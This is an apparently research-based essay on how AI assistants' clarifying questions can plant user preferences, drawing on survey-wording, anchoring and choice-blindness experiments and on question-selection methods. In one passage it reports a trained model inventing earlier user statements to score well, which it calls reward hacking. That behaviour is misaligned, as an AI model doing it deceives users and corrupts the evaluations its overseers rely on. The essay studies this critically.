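Both conditions are matters of degree. The tired user might have answered an open question by mentioning sun but not a beach hotel, in which case the assistant planted only part of the plan. On reflection, they might keep two days by the sea and spend the rest of the week at home. They may also have mixed feelings, and reflection may not lead to a clear answer.

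Planting is easier to estimate in a group than in one person, because a person can hear a question for the first time only once. A split-wording test asks randomly chosen groups the same question in different forms and compares the answers. Suppose 45 of 100 users want a beach when asked "Beach or city?", but only 25 of another 100 do when asked an equally informative neutral question. Everyone then sees the same full range of plans, learns how the wording may have influenced them and has a week to think. If 33 and 25 now want a beach, the gap has shrunk from 20 to 8. The leading question planted a beach holiday in roughly 12 users out of 100, and another 8 took up the idea and kept it. Some of those 8 may just have become attached to it, and the totals wouldn't show users who changed their minds in opposite directions.

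## How do questions change what people want?

Survey researchers have run split-wording tests for decades. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that when two wordings get different answers, researchers learn that the wording matters, but usually not which wording is better. Researchers also rarely tell people afterwards how the wording influenced them and let them reconsider. Most of the experiments therefore show only that people would have answered another question differently. A few follow people for a week or more, which comes closer to showing that a question planted the answer.

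### Answers on a card

In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported how listing possible answers affects survey responses. They asked one group of Americans "What would you most prefer in a job?" and let them answer in their own words. They gave another group the question with a card listing five answers. The researchers sorted the first group's answers into categories afterwards, so the categories in the rows below match the listed answers only roughly.

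| Answer | With the card | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment (free answers: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement (free answers: promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
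| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Working conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the free answers matched nothing on the card, yet only about 1% of the people with the card asked for anything else. Some of the gap may come from vague wording, since a person who wants "a job I like" may mean much the same as someone who picks a feeling of accomplishment. Schuman and Presser therefore wrote a new card based on the free answers and ran two more experiments. The new card still covered only 58% of the free answers, and the groups still differed on the answers they had in common. The card also affected how men and women compared. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but not when they answered freely.

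Letting people add their own answer is only a partial fix. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll about which issue had mattered most to voters in the 2008 US presidential election. Of the people who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered freely. People who heard the list could name something else, but only 8% did, while 43% of the free answers were not on the list. The visible "Other" box that Anthropic suggests to developers may do better, but most users will probably still pick one of the buttons.

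Free answers leave things out too. *Other problems with polls*, a textbook page, reports a survey asking what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of people who had to come up with their own answers mentioned it. Presumably far more than 4.6% valued it but didn't think of it. According to a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, Schuman and Presser did not think they had shown that open questions are better, though they thought it would be a serious mistake to give them up. They also had some indirect evidence that a well-made list can give a truer picture. Witness research favours open questions much more consistently.

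A list written in advance may also miss what people like best. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes how the New York City Mayor's Office had residents choose between pairs of ideas for a greener city. The office began with 25 ideas and let residents add more. Over about four months, 1,436 people took part and proposed 464 new ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents. This doesn't show that residents' ideas were better on average, since they proposed far more of them. But the office is unlikely to have thought of most of those ideas itself.

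Pew usually puts open questions near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a subject are much more likely to mention ideas from those questions. An assistant that asks "Beach or city?" and then "What would you like from the week?" will probably hear about beaches. The order of the options seems to matter less. In one set of experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, the answer that interviewers read first gained only about 2%.

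The way an option is described can considerably change how many people choose it. In January 2002, 52% of Americans told Pew that it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy than on foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism", only 33% chose domestic policy. Similarly, someone who would choose the beach over a "city" might choose "three days in Seville" over the beach.

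### Opinions about a law that doesn't exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion on it. When interviewers first offered a "no opinion" option, the figure dropped to around one in ten, as Sturgis and Smith (2010) recount in *Fictitious issues revisited*. Schuman and Presser got similar results with two real laws that hardly anyone could have heard of.

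People also say they have no opinion on ordinary subjects when a question gives them the chance. According to Kalton and Schuman, asking "Do you have an opinion on...?" first typically raises the share who say they have none by 20 to 25 percentage points. The balance of opinion among those who still answer usually stays about the same, so a pollster who leaves out this first question may still get nearly the right result. An assistant can't rely on errors cancelling out across people, because it books a hotel for each user separately.

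Researchers have offered different explanations for why people give opinions on imaginary laws. The political scientist Philip Converse suggested that people with no opinion answer essentially at random. Schuman and Presser thought that people guess what the law is about and then give a sensible answer based on their guess. Sturgis and Smith found some support for guessing when they asked people in Britain in 2006 about two fictitious bills. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back an "Agricultural Trade Bill", perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries.

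Only 11% to 15% of the British sample took a side, probably because the survey offered a neutral middle answer. People who knew more about politics were less likely to take a side on the trade bill, but people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. For that bill, interest made a bigger difference when the interviewer had asked about it just beforehand. Someone who has just claimed to follow politics may feel they ought to have a view. An assistant could easily create the same pressure by getting a user to agree that they love food and then asking which regional cuisine they prefer.

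Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 adults in Germany for their opinion of several real organisations and six invented ones. The survey was online, so respondents had no interviewer to impress. Half saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question but weren't told so. Without the button, 86% gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court", and with it 63% still did. For the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name doesn't suggest what it does, 40% gave an opinion without the button and 7% with it.

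People answered in about three seconds on average, and quicker answers were more likely to contain an opinion. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people use the name as a clue, but with hardly any thought. Many users who tap "beach" probably do the same. Many of them would choose a "don't know" button if they had one, but fewer would when the options sound pleasant and familiar.

People also tend to agree with whatever they hear. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. Another group was told that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. The two figures would have been about equal if people had responded only to the content. People may agree with an assistant's summary for the same reason.

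### Prices from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for each. A random draw decided whether they would have to buy something, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

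The digits carry no information about a keyboard. Yet students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. For most of the products, the top group offered around three times as much as the bottom group. Psychologists call a number that pulls later estimates towards it an anchor. The students' rankings were much more consistent than their prices, and over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

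Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have only a rough range of prices in mind. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Her digits are 25, and she happens to say she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. From then on, the rare one has to be worth more than $25 to her, and her answers are consistent. Someone watching her shop would see orderly preferences but couldn't tell that they began with her digits.

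A question can influence the price people set even when they have just experienced what they are pricing, so unfamiliar products can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later set their own price for listening to noises of various lengths, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents.

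Other researchers have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the product experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a spreadsheet. In the original, the correlation between number and price was between 0.32 and 0.52. When 79 students set selling prices in the new experiment, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. When other students set buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero, and anchors had no effect on how participants valued lotteries. The products were somewhat different and the students were in a laboratory instead of a classroom, but a result that disappears after such changes isn't very robust. Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and also found a weaker effect.

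Taken together, experiments on anchors and prices show a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments suggested. The effect tends to be larger when the anchor isn't a random number, so the budget ranges in an assistant's question may influence people more than random digits do.

A starting figure can even affect answers about a fact. In a study that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked some families whether their income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said no. With other families, the interviewers started at $25,000 and went down until they heard a yes. The share reporting an income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% when the figures went up and 63.7% when they went down. Perhaps some people gave the answer that would end the questions. An impatient user could do the same when an assistant goes through a series of price bands.

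### Being asked about a plan

A question may change what people do even when it offers no answer and no number. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, tested this with survey data from more than 40,000 American households. Asking people whether they planned to buy a car raised the rate of new-car purchases over the next six months by more than a third, compared with households that were not asked. Only a few households in a hundred buy a new car in half a year, so that is roughly one extra buyer per hundred. Repeated questions made people who had little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had owned the product before.

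The question named no make of car, but it still affected which make people bought. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) found that after being asked about their plans, people who already owned a car acted more in line with their opinions of the brands, while first-time buyers became more likely to buy one of the big brands. It seems the question makes people think about cars, and those without opinions of their own think of the best-known brands. Similarly, "Are you planning to get away this autumn?" might make one user more likely to visit a village they have loved for years, and another, who has no preference, more likely to choose somewhere well known like Barcelona.

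Later studies found a smaller effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who was asked the question ahead of about 59% of those who weren't. In 2015, Rodrigues and colleagues found an average of only 0.09 in trials on health behaviour, such as exercise and screening. They also saw signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, so the true average may be lower still.

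Some consumer researchers have also found that the effect weakens when people learn that such questions can be used to persuade them. A user who already suspects that the assistant is trying to sell them a holiday may be fairly resistant to it.

### Being told what you chose

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

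People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these cases. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, only about a quarter of the swaps were detected. In the rest, people explained why they liked a face they had just turned down, sometimes mentioning a feature that the face they had chosen didn't have. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

In a 2014 follow-up, participants chose between the same pairs a second time and also rated each face on its own. They were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice, and they now found it more attractive. Because the false report influenced a later choice, politeness or inattention probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result.

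Strandberg and colleagues (2018) did the same with politics. They had 140 people mark their positions on current political issues, then secretly moved some of the marks to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also explained the position they supposedly held. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people more involved in politics did not.

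Other laboratories have found choice blindness, though the work on lasting change comes mostly from the Swedish group. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found a similar effect in witnesses. Most failed to notice changes to their own earlier statements and later remembered the altered details.

An assistant can do this by accident. It might summarise a long conversation carelessly, or carry over a wrong note from an earlier one, and begin "Since you prefer the coast...". The user may accept this, particularly if they have never thought hard about it. If the assistant then asks what they like about the coast, giving reasons could lead them to believe that they do prefer it.

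### Being asked why

Giving reasons can also change a choice when nobody has been tricked. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Some posters showed well-known paintings and others were humorous. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these students, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with about 5% of the others. Three weeks later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

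Wilson's explanation is that people mention whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting is beautiful, so a student who has to write down reasons finds better arguments for the caption. The student believes those arguments for a while, and then the first feeling comes back. Something somewhat similar can happen to witnesses, who may find it harder to recognise a face after describing it.

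Of these experiments, this one comes closest to planting a preference. The students probably would not have chosen the humorous poster if they had not been asked for reasons, and many liked it less after living with it. But the study was small, and nobody told the students how the request might have influenced them. Choosing a poster is also almost purely a matter of taste. Asking for reasons may do less harm, or some good, when a choice depends on facts people can list, such as whether a parent can manage the stairs at a rented cottage.

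An assistant that asks "What draws you to the beach?" should therefore not assume that the answer is the real reason. The user may say "the sunshine" because it is the obvious answer, and the assistant may then rule out a grey, quiet stretch of coast that the user would have loved.

### Large effects and small ones

Supplying answers and leaving out a "don't know" option are most likely to change what an assistant books. Each can shift results by 20 percentage points or more in large samples. Telling people they chose something they didn't matters as much when it happens, and asking for reasons may matter for choices that depend on taste. Mentioning a random number or asking about plans probably has little effect on any one user. But a travel company that asks millions of people about their plans could still profit from an effect too small for any of them to notice.

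Questions usually have the most effect on people with weak or unformed preferences. First-time car buyers drifted towards the big brands, while owners followed their own opinions. In earlier work by Wilson and colleagues, giving reasons mainly changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject. Most of these questions would probably sway the user with leave to use up, but not the one who has spent a month looking at pictures of the Algarve.

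However, interest in politics made people more willing to judge a bill that didn't exist, and involvement in politics didn't help people notice that someone had altered their answers. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who is enthusiastic about a subject has settled views on it.

Most of these effects have some counterpart among witnesses:

| Effect on preferences and opinions | Counterpart with witnesses | Parallel |
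|---|---|---|
| People pick from the answers supplied and rarely add their own | A child asked "Kate or Miller?" picks one | Loose: a listed answer may remind a user of something they do want |
| People give opinions on a law that doesn't exist | Witnesses under pressure to answer guess about things that never happened | Close: permission to say "I don't know" helps in both cases |
| An arbitrary number shifts what people would pay | A question about "the twelve demonstrators" raises later estimates of how many there were | Close, but the evidence is stronger for facts than for prices |
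| A question about a plan makes people more likely to act on it | None, because the event is already over | Absent |
| People accept and defend a choice they never made | Witnesses accept altered versions of their own statements | Close |
| Giving reasons changes the choice and lowers later satisfaction | Describing a face can make it harder to recognise | Loose: both involve putting something into words, but only the witness can be shown to be wrong |

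## How do AI assistants choose their clarifying questions?

An assistant can ask only a few questions before the user loses patience, so it has to choose them well. Many products let a language model write whatever question seems to fit. Researchers have been trying to replace this with a calculation. The assistant keeps a probability for each kind of user it may be talking to, estimates how much each possible question would help, and asks the most helpful one. It then updates the probabilities based on the answer and repeats the process until another question would help too little to justify bothering the user.

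Statisticians and decision theorists worked out the two main versions of this calculation in the 1950s and 1960s. In one, the best question is the one that most reduces uncertainty, and in the other it is the one that most improves the decision.

### How much a question should reduce uncertainty

After each answer, the assistant updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(profile | answer) = P(profile) × P(answer | profile) ÷ P(answer)

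The vertical bar means "given". A profile becomes more likely when people with that profile would often give this answer and other people rarely would.

The assistant also needs a measure of how unsure it is. The usual one is entropy, which is zero when one profile is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

H = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + ...)

Here p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities of the profiles. Entropy comes in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is how far the entropy should fall, averaged over the possible answers, with likelier answers counting for more:

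Expected information gain = H before the question − average H after the answer

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to find out how people like things explained. A physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat lower back pain but need different answers. The assistant can ask about 15 features of its answer, such as the level of detail, but it gets only five questions, and users care about two to four of the features on average. The system has learned from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. People who want detail often want worked examples too, so one reply changes the estimated probabilities of many preferences, and the assistant then guesses the ones it never asked about. In tests on simulated users, its answers scored 80.8% for matching what they wanted. A far larger language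 model that had learned to ask by trial and error scored 68.5%, and it seldom changed its next question when users gave different replies.

These guesses also let one bad answer affect several choices. If people who like beaches tend to like seafood and late dinners, the tired user's answer of "beach" will influence the choice of restaurants as well as the hotel.

### What "beach" tells the assistant

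Suppose that 30% of people who ask an assistant for help with a week off prefer a beach, 30% prefer a city and 40% have no preference. If the assistant asks "Beach or city?", those with no preference pick at random.

| Kind of user | Probability before | Chance of answering "beach" | The two multiplied | Probability after "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a beach | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Prefers a city | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
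| No preference | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.5, which is the overall chance of hearing "beach". Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. The assistant should now put the probability that the person really prefers beaches at 0.6.

An assistant that left out the third group, users with no preference, would start with a probability of 0.5 for each trip and be certain after one answer. It would calculate that the question gained one bit of information. The entropy actually fell from 1.57 to 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.6 bits, all of it about which trip people prefer if they prefer one. The question gave no information about whether the user has a preference, because the probability that they have none was 0.4 before the question and is still 0.4 afterwards.

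"Do you already have something in mind?" gains 0.97 bits if people answer honestly, more than "Beach or city?" does. An assistant that left out the third group, the undecided users, would give this question no value because it would expect everyone to say yes. A "no preference" button also helps, even if only half of the undecided users press it. The other half, 0.2 of all users, then split evenly between the two trips, so the probability that someone who says "beach" means it rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75.

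Asking the same question again probably won't help, because people remember what they said. The students who priced wine and keyboards started from arbitrary numbers and were consistent from then on, and a user who has said "beach" once will probably say it again. If undecided users chose afresh each time, half of those who said "beach" would say "city" the second time, and the probability for those who repeated "beach" would also be 0.75.

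Even the correct calculation uses Bayes' rule in a way that assumes asking a question doesn't change the user's preference. The user with leave to use up had no preference before the question but liked the idea of sun after it, so they moved from the third group in the table to the first. The assistant that was wrongly certain about them is now right.

### What an answer is worth

Information gain also doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. If users divide evenly between window and aisle seats and all know which they like, asking about seats gains a full bit. By that measure, the question scores higher than "Beach or city?", even though booking the wrong destination is a much worse mistake than booking the wrong seat.

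The second version of the calculation therefore measures the value of information:

Value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the user's trouble in reading and answering it. Suppose 30% of users prefer a beach trip, 30% prefer the other trip, and 40% have no preference. Users with a preference would give their preferred trip a 10 and the other a 0, and users with no preference would give either trip a 5. If the assistant books the beach without asking, the expected rating is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. If it asks first and books the matching trip, the expected rating is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so asking adds 3. An assistant that ignored users with no preference would expect a rating of 10 after asking, so it would overestimate the gain as 5 and ask too often.

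On this calculation, asking "Do you already have something in mind?" has no value if the assistant must book straight after the answer, because a beach is still worth 5 on average whether the user says yes or no. Learning that someone has no preference is valuable only if the assistant can then do something different for them, such as describing a few possible weeks, including one at home.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this into a working method for language models. The model generates several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it picks a guess, simulates the reply of a user who wants that, and works out how good its best action would be after that reply. It asks the question if that value, minus a penalty for asking,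 is higher than the value of acting now.

The method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences on a test of planning household tasks. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models were poor at judging when to ask, and they asked for clarification less as they put more effort into reasoning.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that, leaving aside the burden of asking, asking is never worse than acting at once, provided the assistant considers enough possible actions. This makes sense if asking doesn't change what the user wants, because the assistant can always ignore a useless answer. But a question that talks someone out of visiting their parent can leave them worse off than no question would have, and the assistant can't undo that. A method that treats the user's intent as fixed can't give such a question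 the negative value it should have.

Sometimes the assistant does better to act first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option, which earlier methods left out, and find that asking often adds nothing when corrections take little effort. That seems right when the assistant has misread a factual question. But when the user is planning a holiday, a finished beach itinerary may be a stronger suggestion than the question "Beach or city?", and a tired user may accept it because it is already there.

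### Who loses when the assistant guesses

A guess based on what most people want will be wrong for people with unusual wishes. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model. Each user has a yes or no preference on n features of the result. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the rest and gets B of the guesses wrong. The user's benefit is:

U = n − k − B

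Each question carries the same penalty as one wrong guess. The model has two groups of users with opposite tastes, though individual users sometimes differ from their group.

Suppose a city has ten places to visit, 70% of visitors like the museums and 30% like the cafés, and each person's taste differs from their group's on one place in ten. An assistant that asks nothing plans for the museum lovers. On average, it gets one place wrong for them, for a benefit of 9, and nine wrong for the café lovers, for a benefit of 1. If the assistant asks everyone about one place and plans the rest to fit the answer, both groups average about 7.4. This is slightly worse for the museum lovers but much better for the café lovers, and it raises the overall average from 6.6.

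This is a good argument for asking, and it applies to the October user, since probably few people who want help with a week off want to spend it at home. But the argument only works if the question allows for unusual preferences. "Beach or city?" leaves out the person who wants to stay home, just as a guess would.

One of Park and colleagues' examples is holiday planning. A visitor doesn't know the city, so she doesn't know which type of visitor she is, and the assistant finds out by asking which of two places she would prefer. Their model assumes that users know their own preferences on every feature, but a visitor who has never seen the city would make up some of her answers on the spot.

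### How models learn to ask

Much of this research follows the approach of two earlier projects. In GATE (generative active task elicitation, 2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model ask people what they wanted, so that users didn't have to write full instructions. In STaR-GATE (2024), Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions. The model practised on simulated people whose backgrounds it couldn't see, and learned from the conversations that led to better final answers.

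Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) use a different kind of practice in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A language model arranges it from general to specific and writes a question for each part. The researchers then delete the parts one at a time, the most specific first, until nothing is left. A second model learns to take a partly empty profile and produce the question that would restore the next missing part.

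The trained model asks about genres before directors, moving from general subjects to specific ones as a police interviewer does. But a police interviewer also moves from open questions to closed ones, while the model only narrows the subject. "Do you like action movies?" counts as a general question in the model's sequence, though an interviewer would call it option-posing.

Another drawback of the practice questions is that the model that wrote them had access to the answers. For a profile that recorded a limited interest in animated musical dramas, it wrote a question asking whether the user had any interest in them. Hardly anyone would ask a stranger that. Interviewers who already know what happened tend to write the same sort of question, and the assistant is learning from questions like these.

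In principle, information gain should favour open questions. A question with two possible answers can never gain more than one bit, and *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier systems for relying on such questions. An invitation to describe the week could gain much more. But to calculate an expected gain, the assistant must know what answers are possible and how likely each is. That is easy with two buttons, but with an open question the assistant has to imagine the answers, and it will mostly imagine ones that fit its existing guesses. If it never thought of the user's mother, for example, it can't count the chance of hearing about her as a reason to ask.

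Tiwari and colleagues' system, which recommends investments, partly solves this. It can compare several kinds of question on one scale, and when a user types something in their own words, a language model turns it into evidence about each preference. But the questions it chooses between to refine its picture of the user are largely closed. The user compares two investments, confirms a rule, or says which of two considerations matters more. Tiwari and colleagues also noticed that always picking the question with the highest predicted gain can favour kinds of question that rarely deliver it, so the system tracks which kinds have recently worked. It stops once its ranking of the investments has been stable for several rounds, though a real investor's answers might become stable for the same reason the students' prices did.

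### Why simulated users don't reveal planting

These systems need thousands of conversations, far more than researchers could easily hold with real people. Researchers therefore test the systems' questions on simulated users, and often train the systems with them too. Like the simulated users that answered from a full description of an image, these users get a profile or an intention at the start, and it stays the same whatever the assistant asks.

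Montazeralghaem and colleagues' simulated user answers from a profile and replies "I don't know" when the profile doesn't cover the subject. In this test, a leading question can therefore do no worse than waste a turn, and when the assistant guesses well, it matches the profile quickly. The test doesn't include a tired user who would answer "beach" because the question suggested it, then regret it.

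Some systems allow for people who have no preference. In Bose and colleagues' method, a user can be indifferent to any feature. But their simulated users report indifference when asked, which many people fail to do. A person who gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court" in three seconds would also have answered "Beach or city?" without having a preference.

Simulated users aren't always faithful, either. In one case Bose and colleagues describe, the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on each answer. The model trained by trial and error began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. Similarly, people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. Bose and colleagues treat the model's behavior as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Their main tests use a simulated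 user who answers briefly and volunteers nothing. This is sensible for comparing methods of asking, but it makes the user harder to lead than many real ones.

The fixed profile also isn't always what the person wanted. In the film study, a language model wrote the profiles from people's past ratings. These profiles predict ratings well, but an assistant that recovers one perfectly has matched another model's description of the person.

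Adding more simulated users wouldn't fix these problems. To measure planting, researchers would need to let the question change what the user wants, then compare that with what the same user would have wanted without the question.

### What deployed assistants ask

The question tools with the fullest public descriptions belong to coding assistants, which often have to settle a choice before writing a program. Some of these descriptions come from copies of the software or from users, so details may change between versions.

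Anthropic's question tool also lets users select several options at once. Claude can attach a preview to an option, for example to show a page layout. In the setting for developers, work stops until the answer arrives. According to a third-party copy of the instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant (*source dump of claude code*), users can always choose "Other" and type their own answer. If Claude recommends an option, it should put that option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label.

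OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has similar rules. *Feat* (Rao, 2026), a January change to its code, limits the model to three questions, preferably one. Each question may have two or three options, each with a sentence on what choosing it would mean, and the recommended option again comes first. The model should offer no options for questions that are free-form by nature. A later change, also called *Feat*, lets a question include an option to type a different answer. In its example, the question is whether to proceed with a plan, the answer shown is "Yes (Recommended)", and the free-form option is turned off.

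LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, includes free text as a separate question type in its tool for asking users questions. The model can let users answer in their own words, choose one option or choose several, and it can make a question optional.

| Tool | Questions with options | Answers in the user's own words | Recommended option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1–4 questions, 2–4 options each | "Other" | First, with a label |
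| Codex, early 2026 | 1–3 questions, 2–3 options each | Questions without options, or an added choice | First, with a label |
| LangChain | One or more questions, one or several choices each | A separate type of question, and "Other" | No instruction to mark one |

Nearly everything in the second column is option-posing under the police ranking. Interviewers of children save such questions for the end. A question with an "Other" box is still option-posing, but recommending an option makes it leading, because the label shows which answer the assistant expects. Offering "A week by the sea (Recommended)", for example, is similar to asking "You'll be wanting some sun, I expect?"

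The label also makes the answer harder to interpret. In the earlier example, 30% of users prefer a beach, 30% prefer a city and 40% have no preference. If three quarters of the undecided users take whatever the assistant recommends, and it recommends the beach, 60% of users will choose the beach but only half of them will prefer it. The other 40% will choose the city, and 75% of them will prefer it. An assistant that gives both answers the same weight will be too confident that users prefer the option it recommended.

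A version of Codex in development in September 2026 could also ask without stopping work. According to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), the question stays in a corner while the assistant carries on, and the user can answer later or skip it. This removes some of the pressure to answer at once. But by the time the user replies, the assistant may have done an hour's work on one of the options, which gives the user a reason to pick it. Listed answers are also easier to give, because pressing a number submits one immediately, while the user has to type any other answer.

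OpenAI's *Deep research* describes a different arrangement in ChatGPT. A model asks about the user's goals, preferences and limits, then rewrites the request and the answers as a longer set of instructions for another model, which does the research. Developers who use the research models directly have to add the first two steps themselves if they want them. The rewriting deserves as much care as the questions, because it could turn "somewhere warm, maybe" into "a beach holiday", just as an officer can change the meaning of a statement by writing it up in his own words. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can review and edit the proposed plan before the research starts, which gives them a chance to catch such changes.

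### The case for offering options

There are good reasons for these designs. Pressing a key takes a second, and many users would abandon a request rather than write a paragraph about it. *Structured Input Showdown*, a programmer's comparison of the tools in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, adds that software is less likely to misread a selected option than a typed sentence.

Recognising something is also easier than thinking of it. When asked what children should learn, far more people chose "to think for themselves" from a list than came up with it unaided. Programmers often have the same difficulty. Someone building their first app may never have heard of the databases they could use, and so be unable to answer "What database would you like?" They could more easily choose from three names with a sentence describing each.

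Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) give some evidence in *When and How to Ask* about when people like to see options. They showed 328 people invented conversations with a recommendation assistant and asked which reply they would prefer. When the user in the conversation had only a vague idea, people mostly preferred a question about general features, such as "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?" As the user's wishes became clearer, they increasingly preferred a choice between particular items. Only about a fifth to a quarter thought either approach would do for every situation. Police interviewers follow roughly the same order, but people's preferences here don't show whether the questions would have brought out what they wanted.

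A user who asks a coding assistant for help may want its recommendation on the database more than a neutral question, and an assistant that hid its opinion would be less helpful. The assistant may well know more than the user about how to reach a goal, but it doesn't know more than the October user about whether they miss their mother. Yet the copied instructions for Claude Code list gathering the user's preferences as the first use of the tool, and the rule about putting the recommended option first applies to questions about preferences too.

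## What happens to people when an AI asks the questions?

A clarifying question can affect what a person does afterwards as well as what they say they want. In one experiment, people who answered an assistant's questions checked its recommendations less carefully. In others, an AI interviewer slightly shifted people's political opinions, and a chatbot that agreed with witnesses led them to report things that never happened. None of these experiments tested whether a question planted a preference, but they suggest how that might happen and why the user might not notice.

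### Less checking

In the smart lock study, Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know what people do after answering an assistant's questions. Each participant did three tasks, such as buying earbuds or choosing a flat in Chicago. Each task had three fixed requirements, which stayed on the screen beside the chat. The lock, for instance, had to be in place within a week. Half of the participants answered two questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and half saw a recommendation straight away. One of each person's three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

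The flawed recommendations still matched what people had said. For example, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves would read about one that they could fit but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted it unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted it when it was sound | 61% | 76% |
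| Accepted it when it was flawed | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a different option as a matter of taste | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both sound and flawed. The gap between how often people accepted sound and flawed recommendations was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 percentage points), so the questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling them apart. If 90 out of 100 recommendations were sound, people who had answered questions would accept 13 or 14 more of the sound ones and one more of the flawed ones. Those extra sound choices are worth one more mistake when people are choosing earbuds they can return, but may not be when the mistake is a flight on the wrong day.

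The harm was mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those parts, people kept the faulty paragraph 72% of the time and pointed out the error 23% of the time. When it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, those figures were 59% and 37%. People who had answered no questions kept 57% of faulty paragraphs, so the questions made little difference outside the parts they covered. If the October user says they must be home by Friday and then chooses the beach, they may be less likely to notice a return flight on Saturday, because the trip feels settled.

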